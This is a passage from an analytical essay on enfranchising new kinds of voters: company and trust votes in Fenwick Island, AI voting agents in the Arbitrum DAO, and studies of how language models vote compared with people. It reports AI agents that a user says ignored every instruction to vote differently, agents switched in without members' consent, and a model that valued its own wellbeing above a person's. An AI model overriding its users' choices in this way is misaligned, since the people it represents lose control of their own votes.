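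Politicians may also respond to voters before they know how those voters will behave. In 1921 Congress passed the Sheppard-Towner Act, which gave the federal Children's Bureau more than a million dollars a year for five years to improve the health of mothers and children. Women had just gained the vote nationwide, and nobody yet knew how they would use it. The historian J. Stanley Lemons, whom Miller's draft quotes, wrote that Congress acted mainly out of "fear of being punished at the polls" by a women's bloc. Cascio and Shenhav's findings show that women didn't unite behind one party.

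Public money also helps a minority because it can be divided. A politician has to disappoint somebody on a yes-or-no question, but a budget can include a school for one group and a road for another. Cascio and Washington argue that politicians had especially good reason to court Black Southerners, who lived in identifiable places and tended to vote together. Theorists disagree about whether politicians gain most by rewarding loyal supporters or undecided voters, but on either view they gain nothing by spending on people who can't vote.

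The change could be quite cynical, since it didn't require politicians to change their minds about race. George Wallace promised "segregation forever" when he became governor of Alabama in 1963. In his 1971 inaugural address he said the state belonged to Black and white people alike, and during that term he crowned a Black homecoming queen at the University of Alabama. Other white politicians kept talking like segregationists to white audiences while quietly delivering services to Black neighbourhoods.

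Electoral competition seems to affect whether newly enfranchised people win office, as well as how policy changes. When Romania joined the European Union in 2007, Romanians living in Italy gained the right to vote and stand in municipal elections. *Immigrant Rights Expansion and Local Integration* (Ferlenga and Kang, 2025) found that more Romanian-born candidates won council seats afterwards, especially in competitive races.

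### Whether existing voters changed their minds

Policy may change after the vote is extended partly because living and voting alongside newcomers changes what existing voters want. The evidence on this is limited and mixed.

*Political Integration of Foreigners* (Koukal and Portmann, 2020) found that after non-citizens in Switzerland gained the vote, citizens became more sceptical of further immigration but tended to be less ethnocentric towards the foreigners already living among them. *Non-citizen voting rights and political participation of citizens*, which followed Swiss households from 1999 to 2014, found that political participation rose after the reform among citizens, a group that includes people with an immigrant background.

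IZA's *Immigration of poor voters increases redistribution* reports that the West German migration had a lasting effect on preferences for redistribution. This is weaker evidence that anyone changed their mind, because migrants who favour redistribution, and later their children, can raise a district's support for it on their own. To measure changes among existing voters, a study would have to follow the same individuals from before the reform, as the Swiss household data do.

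### How far artificial voters resemble these newcomers

Politicians courted Black Southerners because they could tell what this group wanted and expected it to vote together. Neither condition requires voters to be human, and both could hold even more strongly for AI systems with stable, shared preferences. But the size of the effects in these studies is a poor guide to how large an effect artificial voters would have, because old and new voters differed only modestly and the reforms limited how many people gained the vote.

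Swedish non-citizens worked in the same economy as Swedes and paid the local taxes they helped to raise. American women mostly lived with male voters, whose children also benefited when diphtheria became rarer. Black Southerners' gains from the state were largely in school funding, which white families wanted too. These groups disagreed with existing voters about priorities, sometimes bitterly, but nearly everyone in them needed clean water, safe streets and schools for their children. AI agents may not share these needs. For example, an agent voting on how much water a city should supply may want the water only for cooling.

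The number of newcomers was also roughly known in advance. Sweden's three-year residence requirement made about 210,000 people eligible, and nobody could double that number before election day. Women made up about 46% of adults in a typical American state, and their turnout took decades to reach its full level. Parties had time to learn what the new voters wanted, and existing voters had time to organise against it. Artificial voters could all vote in the first election after they gained the right, and their number might double before the second.

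Finally, no one could directly change the newcomers' preferences. A Swedish party that wanted Finnish workers to care less about schools had to persuade them, and they could refuse. The company that makes an AI system can retrain it between elections, so a politician who wants the votes of 10,000 agents might do better to lobby the company than to offer the agents anything.

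## Fenwick Island: a town where companies and trusts vote

Fenwick Island is a beach town in Delaware with about 400 full-time residents and 800 properties. Since it was incorporated in 1953, it has let people who own property there but live elsewhere vote in council elections. In 2008 the state legislature amended the town's charter to extend this vote to "artificial entities" that own property, such as companies, partnerships and trusts. (In a trust, one person holds property for the benefit of another, or sometimes for their own benefit.) Fenwick Island is one of five Delaware towns that let such entities vote, according to News From The States.

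The charter's wording appears in Karsnitz (2026), a court judgment on the practice in *American Civil Liberties Union of Delaware v. The Town of Fenwick Island*. To vote, an entity must be on Delaware's own register and own its property by 1 March before the election. Each entity has one vote, however many parcels it owns. It uses a notarised power of attorney to authorise a US citizen aged 18 or over to cast its ballot.

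Most of the entities are trusts. The mayor, Natalie Magdeburger, told WHYY (*‘The stuff of science fiction’*) that families set up the vast majority of them for estate planning, and that owners who pay the town's taxes and live under its ordinances should have a say. A couple who live elsewhere and own a beach house in their own names can vote in Fenwick Island, but if they put the house in a trust so that their children can inherit it more easily, they lose that right unless the trust can vote.

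### Counting the entities' votes

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Delaware used town records to count the entities. Its *Appellant's Opening Brief* (2026) reports that 214 were on the voter roll in October 2025, about 12% of registered voters. In the August 2024 council election, 109 entities voted, casting about 23% of the ballots.

The percentages are less certain than the counts. If 214 entities are 12% of the roll, the roll has nearly 1,800 names. But Maryland Coast Dispatch's *3 Incumbents, 1 Newcomer Elected To Fenwick Town Council* (2023) reports 719 ballots and a turnout of 77% for the 2023 election, which implies about 930 registered voters. The 214 entities would be 23% of a roll that size.

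The number of ballots in 2024 is unclear too. The minutes in Town of Fenwick Island's *Board of Elections Certification of Election Meeting* (2024) list 76, 98 and 98 votes on three machines, which makes 272, but give the total as 174. The ACLU's 23% fits a total of 467, which is 272 plus the 195 absentee ballots that voters requested. If the minutes list one machine twice and 174 is right, there were at most 369 ballots and the entities cast about 30% of them. The candidates' totals fit this lower figure better, because voters would have used 94% of the votes available to them, the same as in 2023, compared with only 75% if there were 467 ballots.

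Four candidates stood for three seats. The town's *Meeting of the Board of Elections* (2024) records which of them lived there.

| Candidate | Status | Votes | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Rymer | resident | 298 | yes |
| Richard Benn | non-resident | 269 | yes |
| Susan Brennan | non-resident | 266 | yes |
| James Simpson | resident | 211 | no |

Brennan beat Simpson by 55 votes, and the ACLU stresses that the entities cast more votes than that. They could have changed the result, but only by heavily favouring Brennan. Ballots that named both candidates, or neither, did not affect the gap. Without the entities, Simpson would have finished ahead only if they had given Brennan at least 56 more votes than they gave Simpson. If every entity chose exactly one of the two, 83 of the 109 would have had to choose Brennan. If the entities voted like everybody else, Brennan beat Simpson by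 about 40 votes among the humans.

There is some reason to suspect that the entities favored Brennan over Simpson, because they qualify to vote as non-resident owners and Brennan was a non-resident, while Simpson lived in the town. But Rymer, a resident, got more votes than anyone, and Simpson had come last of eight candidates in 2023. The ACLU could find out which entities voted but not whom they voted for, so the model town's N is known here but its q is not. There were between 30 and 42 entity ballots for every 100 human ones, enough to defeat a measure that 60% of humans supported if nine in ten entities opposed it.

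In 2023, when four seats were open, the winners got between 358 and 372 votes and the losers between 296 and 316. Such tight clusters suggest that many people voted for one of two slates. Entities that preferred the same slate could then have affected several seats at once, although the number of entity ballots that year isn't clear.

### The vote dilution claim

The ACLU sued the town in December 2025. Delaware's constitution requires that "All elections shall be free and equal", and the ACLU argued that entity voting breaks this rule through vote dilution, which makes some people's votes less effective without stopping them from voting. American courts have mostly applied the idea to electoral districts. If one district has twice as many people as another and both elect one representative, a vote in the larger district counts for half as much. Mapmakers can also draw boundaries that weaken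 the votes of a racial minority or a political party.

Fenwick Island has a single district, so the ACLU had to argue instead that adding entities to the electorate dilutes the votes of the humans in it. A council has wide powers over local life, and most of them are unrelated to any special interest of a trust or company. The closest precedents concern non-resident landowners. In 1986 a federal court ruled that North Beach, Maryland, could not enfranchise non-resident owners, who made up 11% of its voters, without a compelling reason. In 1989 another court struck down a Chattanooga rule that let non-residents vote if they owned even a trivial amount of property.

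But in 1997 a federal appeals court upheld non-resident voting in Mountain Village, Colorado, where an owner needed at least half of the title to a property to vote, and artificial entities could not vote. One of the court's reasons was that nobody could gain extra votes by dividing a property into many small shares. According to the ACLU of Delaware, Fenwick Island sets no minimum share and no limit on how many entities can vote through one property.

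Judge Craig Karsnitz dismissed the case in May 2026, before trial. At this stage a judge asks whether the alleged facts, if true, would amount to a legal wrong. Karsnitz drew on earlier cases in which courts treated an election as equal if every ballot had the same influence. He found that the ACLU hadn't shown a violation of the town charter's principle of "one person/entity, one vote". Because the legislature had approved the charter, the ACLU also had to overcome a strong presumption that it was constitutional.

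Judge Karsnitz compared the ballots in the election with one another, and they all counted the same, while the ACLU compared the election with the humans-only baseline. Equal weighting doesn't resolve the ACLU's complaint, because ballots would still count equally if entities outnumbered residents ten to one. Karsnitz thought legislators should decide who votes.

He added that a federal equal protection claim would also have failed. The ACLU had not alleged that the entities vote as a bloc and usually defeat the candidates whom humans prefer, and he called the suggestion that they had affected the 2024 result speculative. No court has heard evidence on how the entities vote, and such evidence would be hard to get. In cases about race, experts often compare results across precincts with different racial makeups, but a town with one small district offers little to compare.

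Karsnitz opened his judgment by asking what a person is and quoted at length from a short essay by Diogo Joao Baptista Gomes in the magazine *Philosophy Now*. Gomes argues that a company is a person in law and a humanoid robot is not, because legal personhood depends entirely on legal recognition. He adds that a robot might qualify by philosophical criteria such as rationality and the use of language, while a company doesn't. Karsnitz did not rule on robots, but in his conclusion he mentioned HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and called visions of it or of large corporations controlling a small town "frightening and the stuff of science fiction". His test for an equal election would not rule out such control if a legislature gave each computer or corporation one vote.

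### The appeal and the proposed amendment

The ACLU appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court in June 2026. The court agreed to hear the appeal quickly because the town was due to vote on 1 August, but too few candidates came forward and the town cancelled the election. The next election is due in August 2027, according to Delaware Public Media's *ACLU of Delaware's opening brief in case against Fenwick filed* (2026). The judges heard the case in September, and ACLU of Delaware reports that they paused it on 13 November.

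The pause gives legislators until 30 June 2027 to consider House Bill 430, which would amend the state constitution so that only natural persons (human beings) can vote. The legislature passed the bill in June 2026 and must pass it again in its next session. If it does, the lawsuit will probably be unnecessary, as the ACLU's lawyer Andrew Bernstein acknowledged in CoastTV's *Delaware Supreme Court pauses Fenwick Island voting lawsuit*.

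Each side has used the bill to support its case. Town of Fenwick Island's *Appellee's Answering Brief* (2026) argues that if legislators have to amend the constitution to ban entity voting, the constitution must allow it now. The ACLU answered that the bill's main sponsor in the state Senate, Kyra Hoffner, had described it as making an existing principle explicit. The bill is weak evidence for either reading, since legislators may ban something because they think it is lawful or because they want to remove doubt.

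A ban might also remove fewer voters than the ACLU's figures suggest. Neither the lawsuit nor the bill would stop non-residents from voting as individual owners. A couple whose house is in a family trust could move it back into their own names and vote again, if voting mattered enough to them to change their estate plans. The humans-only result is therefore less certain, because it subtracts all 109 ballots as if none of the people behind them would have voted in their own names.

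It is hard to judge how far residents accept the arrangement. Nobody challenged it in court for 17 years, and the town points out that the ACLU has not named a single resident who says that the entities dilute their vote. But residents may have stayed silent because they didn't know about the rule or because suing is expensive. Elsewhere in Delaware, Seaford narrowly approved a similar charter change in 2023, but it failed to win the required two-thirds in the state legislature, according to WMDT's *ACLU-DE Appeals Voting Suit Against Fenwick Island* (2026).

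Bernstein told CoastTV that democratic legitimacy rests on the consent of the individuals subject to its decisions. The mayor argues that absent owners are subject to them too, through taxes and ordinances. A resident who loses to a neighbour's family trust might accept that argument, but it would be less persuasive if the winning votes came from companies formed in order to vote.

### Newark and the City of London

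Something like this reportedly happened in Newark, a larger Delaware city, where one manager voted many times in a referendum through separate companies. The companies already existed and Newark's rules gave each of them a vote, so the manager didn't need to create new voters. Virginia Law Weekly's *ACLU Sues Over Corporate Voting Rights* describes the loophole and concludes that Fenwick Island's one-vote rule closes it.

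The charter's wording leaves it somewhat unclear whether one person could vote through several companies. An owner with two parcels has one vote, and so does a resident who also owns property. But two companies with the same owner are legally separate, and the provisions that Karsnitz quotes don't expressly make them share a vote. If each can vote, someone could gain influence by forming companies and giving each a small share of a house. Delaware had more than 2.1 million active business entities in 2024, about four times the number of people who voted in its statewide elections that year. Only entities that own property in Fenwick Island could vote there, but this is a weak limit because there is no minimum share.

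The City of London, London's historic financial district, bases business votes on the number of workers instead. Fewer than 10,000 people live there and more than half a million work there. Under the City of London (Ward Elections) Act 2002, a business with up to nine workers can appoint one voter. Larger businesses can appoint one for every five workers up to 50, and then one more for every additional 50, so a firm with 500 workers can appoint 19. A company with no workers can't appoint any, which blocks the simplest version of the Newark loophole.

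A company could still gain voters, at least on paper, by splitting a real workforce into smaller firms. Ten firms with 50 workers each can appoint 100 voters between them, five times as many as one firm with 500. The scale deliberately favours small businesses so that a few banks don't dominate the electorate. The appointed voters cast secret ballots, so their employer can't check whether they voted in its interest.

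### Whose values a company's ballot expresses

The town argues that only humans vote in Fenwick Island, because a human casts every ballot. In *ACLU v Fenwick Supreme Court Reply Brief Final* (2026), the ACLU of Delaware replies that a person who votes on behalf of an entity owes it legal duties, so "the vote belongs to the artificial entity". On this view, a human can cast a ballot on behalf of an entity whose interests differ from those of the humans in the town.

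How much an entity's interests differ from those of the person who votes for it depends on the entity. When a couple control the trust that owns their beach house, the trust's interests are more or less their own. The manager of a company that owns a shop has more of a conflict. She might personally want the town to spend more on its beach but vote for lower property taxes because that benefits the shareholders. Even so, the shareholders are people who want the money for ordinary human purposes, and residents could have the same disagreement among themselves.

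The 109 entity ballots therefore show that a legislature can add a large group of non-human voters with a few lines in a charter, and that a court may uphold this without knowing how the group votes. But they don't show what happens when no human shares the values behind a ballot. If a state let AI systems run companies, Fenwick Island's charter would still require an adult citizen to cast each company's vote, but that citizen might simply follow the AI's instructions.

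## Arbitrum: AI agents given votes in an online organisation

Software can vote directly in the online organisation that governs Arbitrum, unlike in Fenwick Island, where a person casts every ballot, including the companies' ballots. AI agents began voting in the organisation in early 2025, using voting power that its members had lent out to attract more human voters.

Arbitrum is a network that makes transactions on the Ethereum blockchain cheaper. People who hold its digital token, ARB, govern it through a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), where they vote on the rules and on how to spend a shared treasury. Each token carries one vote. Holders who don't want to follow every proposal can delegate their votes to somebody who does. In March 2025, about 240,000 delegates had a combined 320 million ARB of voting power, according to Dune's *Arbitrum DAO*.

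### From a dozen voters to 150 agents

Someone with a few hundred dollars' worth of ARB has little reason to vote, because so few tokens almost never change a result. Event Horizon's *Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool* (2024) proposed to fix this by borrowing 7 million ARB of voting power from the treasury for a year. Anyone could join the pool with a free pass. All 7 million votes would go to whichever side won among the people who took part, so each person would have more power when fewer took part. Event Horizon expected this to draw people in, and expected the pool to be about the 15th largest delegate, too small to flip a typical proposal. The DAO approved the proposal in September 2024.

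Event Horizon had hoped for over 2,600 voters, but its mid-term report gives an average of 10 to 15 per proposal for the first six months. With 15 voters, each one directed the votes of about 467,000 ARB. A critic replying to updates that Event Horizon (2024) posted on the DAO's forum pointed out that many of these voters were already delegates. The pool was therefore partly giving extra votes to people who already had plenty.

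Event Horizon concluded that people wanted influence but not the work of reading and debating proposals, so it gave each user an AI agent that took a couple of minutes to set up. Event Horizon's *Technical specifications* explains that, for every agent, a language model automatically receives each new proposal along with the agent's personality, memory and material such as forum discussions. The model votes for or against, or abstains, and records its reasons, and Event Horizon signs the vote. Users could tell their agent to vote differently, though one wrote on the forum that every attempt had failed. Two weeks after the switch there were about 150 agents.

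Event Horizon insisted that its agents were proxies for their users, and said it did not want thousands of independent agents deciding a DAO's future. But it had no good measure of how faithfully the agents followed their users. It planned to ask users after votes, and otherwise to treat continued use as a sign of satisfaction. Since an agent keeps voting until somebody stops it, continued use could also mean that the user had forgotten about it.

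Its main defence was that 1,000 agents with 95% accuracy represent people better than ten humans who cast their own votes. The 95% figure was illustrative, and the argument also depends on which side the errors favour. Suppose 550 of the 1,000 users favour a proposal and 450 oppose it. If every agent has the same 5% chance of voting against its user's view, the proposal should receive about 545 votes and pass. But if the agents share a model biased against the proposal, and all 50 errors turn a yes into a no, the vote is tied at 500 each.

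### The vote to take the power back

In May 2025, L2BEAT, a delegate that had voted for the original loan, asked the DAO to reconsider it. By then the pool was the 19th largest delegate. L2BEAT's proposal, *Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, offered three options, and the vote ended on 5 June.

| Option | Votes (millions of ARB) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the loan at 7 million | 1.0 | 0.5% |
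| Cut it to 100,000 | 139.1 | 69.8% |
| Cut it to zero | 15.8 | 7.9% |
| Abstain | 43.5 | 21.8% |

Most of the objections were about procedure. The members had lent their votes to bring in more people, and Event Horizon had switched to agents without asking them. L2BEAT thought agents were a good idea. In the forum discussion of L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, several delegates said they were open to experiments with AI but wanted a new vote first. Some of those who chose zero worried about the precedent of letting a project change its purpose while keeping 7 million votes.

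Other objections were about the agents themselves. One delegate wrote in the same discussion that it was unclear how the agents made decisions, what values guided them or where to see their voting record. SEEDGov, another delegate, asked who controlled the 187 active agents, given that only 18 individuals had voted in December. A third complained that people with no money at stake were deciding for those who had some, and added that a human delegate is at least responsible for the vote.

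The delegate who asked about the agents' values also said that the pool had done no harm in nearly a year. This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders could not check whether each agent had represented its user well. Event Horizon published the pool's votes and a summary of the reasons, but only an agent's own user could see its full reasoning. GMX's governance committee tried the agents and found them responsive and helpful, but this doesn't show whether they represented their users well.

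The most practical argument for keeping the loan was that it helped Arbitrum reach its quorum, the minimum participation that makes a vote valid. Arbitrum was struggling to do so and was considering lowering the threshold for constitutional changes from 5% to 4.5% of the votable tokens. One delegate calculated that removing 7 million reliable votes would cancel about a quarter of the benefit of that change. Others replied that quorum was a separate problem, and FranklinDAO suggested lending the tokens to active human delegates instead. A few people wanted a smaller cut in the loan, to 500,000 or 1 million ARB, but this was not among the options.

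Event Horizon supported the cut, and so did its pool, with 189 votes for reducing the loan to 100,000, 25 for keeping it unchanged, three for reducing it to zero and one abstention. The result is weak evidence of selflessness, because the agents' own operator had publicly endorsed the proposal and some users may have told them how to vote.

### Whether the pool decided anything

Neither Event Horizon in its reports nor the delegates in their discussion named a decision that the pool's votes changed. Its 7 million ARB were about 3.5% of the votes cast on the loan, and the cut would have passed easily without them. The pool also lost at least once. Event Horizon recorded it as voting against STEP 2.0, a treasury investment programme, but the programme was running by June 2025, according to the *Arbitrum Token Flow Report* (2025).

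The agents often agreed with one another. Of 191 votes in the pool, 178 supported the lower quorum, and Event Horizon reported that in another DAO, Scroll, 127 of 130 backed a new constitution. This resembles the bloc of similar voters in the model town, but the proposals may simply have been popular. Before the agents arrived, voters in the pool had supported a Scroll research project by a similar margin, 55 of 59.

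On other questions the agents split. In December 2025 the pool voted 187 to 173, with 11 abstentions, against a plan to pay delegates for voting, according to Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] Rewarding Active Delegates (RAD) Program*. The users may have given their agents different instructions, or the model may have been inconsistent on a close question. Under the pool's rule, the winning side directed all of the votes, so the agents acted as a bloc even when they disagreed.

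That rule also made the pool easier to capture. Shortly before the switch to agents, somebody had used fake accounts to vote in it. Event Horizon responded by checking internet addresses and argued that capture would get harder as the number of genuine agents grew. This is true if the genuine agents agree, but in the December ballot, 15 more votes in favour, from fake or real accounts, would have reversed the pool's position.

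Event Horizon offered to make the pool abstain from any contentious vote that it was likely to decide. The pool then wouldn't have chosen the winner, but it could still have made the vote valid, because abstentions count towards Arbitrum's quorum, while votes against normally don't. In the 2024 discussion of the *Delegate to a public access, public good citizen enfranchisement pool* proposal, SEEDGov put the loan at barely 7% of the quorum for a binding vote, so the pool's abstention would have mattered only when participation was already close to the minimum.

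### Votes on loan

The DAO could take the votes back because a group of signers working for it held the 7 million tokens, and Event Horizon could only direct the tokens' votes. The signers could also force the pool to abstain. Recalling the loan required an ordinary off-chain vote rather than the slower binding procedure, and Event Horizon could not veto it. After the June vote, the signers started a transaction to return 6.9 million ARB to the treasury.

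This is a useful safeguard because members don't have to predict how the agents will behave before letting them in. But it works only while the borrowed votes are few, because the pool could vote on its own recall. If it had voted against the cut with 3.5% of the votes, overruling it would have taken just under 52% of the other votes, assuming a simple majority. If it had held a third of the votes, overruling it would have taken at least 75% of the others, and with half it could have blocked the recall altogether. A DAO could avoid this by barring borrowed votes from any ballot on their own recall.

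Members also have to notice that something has changed. Here they noticed quickly because Event Horizon announced the switch itself. A vote that others can withdraw whenever they dislike how the holder uses it is hardly a right to vote. That may be fine for a proxy agent whose user keeps their own tokens, but it would be inadequate for an artificial voter that was owed the right to vote.

### What became of the agents

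*Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* reports that the Arbitrum loan expired around September 2025 without renewal, effectively ending the project. It also states that more than 200 agents processed over $204 million in votes, but Event Horizon had announced the $204 million figure in October 2024, before it had any agents.

The pool's ballots continued for a while after the loan expired, although it is unclear how many tokens still backed them. The December vote drew 371 ballots, but by March 2026 participation had fallen to two, as Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] Automate the Consolidation of Idle Funds into the Treasury Management Portfolio* (2026) shows. When Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *[ARBITRUM] Approve Release of Frozen ETH*, asked the DAO to release funds recovered after a theft, the pool's ballot had no votes about three hours before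 it closed. The agents voted automatically, so the drop more likely came from Event Horizon shutting down the electorate it had created in two weeks than from hundreds of people losing interest in the same few months.

*Lessons Learned* lists several related services that also closed, including x23.ai, which used AI to summarise proposals across 29 DAOs and shut in September 2025, and Tally, a large voting platform that shut in March 2026. It attributes the closures mainly to lack of money, since DAOs rarely pay well for tools that everybody can use. In Event Horizon's case, it also cites the unauthorised switch to agents. The closures are therefore weak evidence about whether AI agents vote well.

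Work on the idea has continued since the first projects ended. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has proposed personal AI agents that learn an individual's preferences and vote without being asked each time. An agent trained on one person could represent that person more accurately than one set up with a two-minute questionnaire, but the person would still need a way to catch its mistakes. NEAR, a blockchain network, has launched a voting system called House of Stake, which is funded by newly issued tokens and so does not have to seek grants. NEAR's roadmap begins with AI assistants, continues with AI delegates and ends with an AI chief executive. Unlike a personal agent, an AI delegate with many supporters could not vote as all of them wished when they disagreed.

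### An agent that agreed with 92.5% of results

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested how an AI agent would have voted on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, 349 of them from Arbitrum. The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. It read each proposal and the forum discussion, looked at similar past proposals and market data, and chose the option it judged best for the organisation's long-term growth. Its choice matched the actual result 92.5% of the time. Human voters who had voted at least five times were on the winning side 76.6% of the time on average.

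Capponi and colleagues conclude that such an agent could stand in for an average voter. But most of these votes were easy to predict. The winning option received 94% of the voting power on average, so an agent could score well just by recognising what was popular. The agent matched the result in only 54.2% of the 156 proposals where the winner had 60% or less. Those proposals were under 5% of the total but made up more than a quarter of the cases where the agent disagreed with the outcome.

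The agent could also see the running vote count, but this made little difference. When the researchers had it decide at the start, without the count or the discussion, it still matched 91.7% of results.

A bigger difficulty is that people with different values often vote the same way. If an upgrade makes transactions cheaper and safer, someone who wants low fees will support it, and so will an investor who wants the token's price to rise. An agent instructed to maximise growth will support it too, but its vote doesn't show which of them it would side with if low fees and profits conflicted.

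DAO vote results also mostly reflect the wishes of large token holders. On the contested proposals, the agent agreed with 66.8% of individual voters on average, but with only 45.3% of the voting power. It was closer to the typical participant than to the largest holders, so a low rate of agreement with results could even be a good sign. A better test of shared values would compare an agent's answers with those of particular people on questions that divide them, as experiments with AI stand-ins for voters do.

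## How language models vote compared with people

The number of artificial voters needed to change a result depends heavily on q, the share of them that supports the measure. No large group of independent AI agents has voted in a public election, so researchers estimate how such agents would vote by asking language models political questions and comparing their answers with people's.

### How researchers measure a model's preferences

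The simplest way to compare a model with people is to give it a survey that people have already answered. This is cheap, and plenty of human answers are available, but survey questions tend to be more abstract than the bills people vote on.

Researchers can also infer a ranking from many forced choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as global poverty falling by 10% or the model receiving a kayak. The model had to name the outcome it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, in both orders, and then fitted a formula in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The chance that the model chooses x over y is

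Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. When the fitted utilities also predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting, a single ranking explains most of what the model does. The fit was better for larger models. The largest ones preferred A to B, B to C and C to A less than 1% of the time, so they come close to having values in the modest sense of making stable, consistent choices.

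The study method closest to actual voting is a mock election, in which language models cast ballots on a question that people have also voted on, and researchers compare the results.

### Forty-eight Swiss referendums

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models a survey and a mock vote. The survey was Smartvote, which Swiss candidates fill in before elections and which asks about specific policies, such as a national minimum wage. Barmettler compared the answers of 66 models with those of 184 members of the lower house of parliament. All 66 models fell within a narrow range to the left of the average member. Their answers generally agreed most with those of the Social Democrats and the Greens, and least with those of the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

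Nine leading models then voted on 48 federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. The models were given the short official summary in German and asked to answer yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always refused, which left eight models. On these votes, most of the models agreed more with the centre and centre-right parties. Their agreement with the Social Democrats had been 4 percentage points higher than with the Centre party on the survey, but was 22 points lower on the referendums. A model's position on the survey didn't predict how it voted, although a modest link could easily go undetected in a sample of eight.

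One explanation is that referendum proposals are specific bills with costs, and left-wing parties recommend change more often. A model that is more inclined to vote no when given a specific bill will then look more conservative, even if it doesn't particularly favor the right. Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large fit this explanation well. They voted yes on 3 and 8 of the 48 proposals, respectively, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Many agents like these in an electorate would make every change harder to pass, much as a supermajority rule does.

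GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side in 97.9% of the referendums and Grok in 60.4%. In referendums where the winners had 55% of the vote or less, the models voted with them between 38.5% and 92.3% of the time. The highest rates may be partly due to memorization, since most of the results were public before the companies released the models. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement on later referendums, but this is a weak test because some models had few later votes. Command A and Llama 4 Maverick, for example, had only eight each. Command A's agreement fell from 80% to 75%, and Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 75% to 62.5%.

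### How much the models agree with one another

On Smartvote, leading models from 19 families averaged an agreement score of 92.3%, compared with 88.6% for politicians within the same party. The score is lenient, because two respondents who differ by one step on every question, such as "yes" against "rather yes", still get about 94%. Even so, models from rival companies answered more alike than party colleagues did. Barmettler also found no systematic difference between models from different countries. A town might therefore end up with a voting bloc even if it bought its agents from several suppliers to avoid one.

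Mazeika and colleagues found that models' rankings become more similar as the models become more capable, and suspect overlapping training data is the cause. When they compared models with politicians on 150 US policy proposals, the models clustered together on the left. But another language model simulated the politicians, so the comparison is better evidence that the models resemble each other than of how far they are from real politicians.

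Models can share the average human view but vary less than people do. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten leading models and 47 people a questionnaire about values and had them respond to everyday dilemmas. Across 3,000 dilemmas, the choices of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or above, while the people's choices varied widely. On average, though, models and people chose similarly. If people split 55 to 45 on a measure because their values differ, agents that all hold the average view might support it almost unanimously. Their votes could then carry it past a two-thirds threshold, as in the cooperative's vote on its constitution.

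Models may not be average in this way. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) places most leading models at an extreme of the range of human values, with closed models further out than open-weight ones. A sample of 47 people is also too small to establish what the average person values.

The models are not always so uniform. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced them to favour one value over another, and found systematic differences between model families. In the Swiss referendums, Llama voted yes on 65% of the 48 proposals and Grok on 6%, so they disagreed on at least 28. Similar survey answers are therefore weak evidence that different models would vote as a bloc, though copies of one model are much more likely to do so.

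Swiss referendums on taxes, health and immigration also provide little evidence of how agents would vote on questions that affect them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models a choice of tasks and made them carry out the one they chose. The models avoided tedious work and preferred tasks that called for the kind of text they produce when left to write freely. Mazeika and colleagues found that the choices of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If agents voted on such preferences, they might agree far more about a proposal on AI working conditions than about a new motorway.

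### Whether the answers depend on the wording

A model's vote may reveal little about its values if changing the order of the list changes the vote. An early mock election showed how large this problem could be. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) used data from an online experiment in which 180 university students voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on 24 possible projects in Zurich. They then had GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 cast 180 ballots each. The students were the most willing to choose expensive projects. GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured transport, especially cycling, and LLaMA-2 preferred cheaper projects and ones for children. When voters could approve any number of projects, the students approved between 2 and 24, while GPT-4 Turbo typically approved five.

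The experiment used four kinds of ballot: approving any number of projects, approving exactly five, ranking five, and dividing ten points among them. The researchers compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The average τ between ballot types was 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2.

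Reversing the order of the projects changed LLaMA-2's ranking so much that the new ranking had a τ of −0.2 with the original. GPT-4's ranking changed less, but reversing the projects' identification numbers instead moved some of its least popular projects up the ranking. The students never saw a reversed list, so it is unclear how much more sensitive the models were than people.

These are old models, and later tests found more consistency. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the same questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different wording, with different labels for the options, and in the middle of long software logs. The models' rankings stayed much the same. When a model kept answering "A" regardless of the order of the options, this seemed to indicate indifference. Counting such answers as a 50–50 split made the fitted rankings better at predicting the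 model's other choices.

This argument is better support for the idea that models have values than for relying on their votes. Researchers can ask a question in both orders and average the answers, but a ballot usually lists the options only once. If a thousand indifferent agents all chose the first option, it would gain a thousand votes because of its position. Election officials could prevent this by giving half the agents the options in reverse order.

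Newer models also differ a lot in how stable their answers are. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages on 97.9% of the referendums, but Mistral did so on only half. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% of the time in Romansh, although it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models can choose coherently between investments and still be swayed by where an option appears in a list. Wang and colleagues found that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable, so this instability may decrease.

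The preferences that models express may not affect what they do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) argues that researchers should test this link rather than assume it. This doubt matters less for voting than for most behaviour, because a ballot is a forced choice. But the Swiss models voted differently from how they answered a survey, so a town would learn more about how models would vote from a trial vote on its own past proposals than from a general survey of values.

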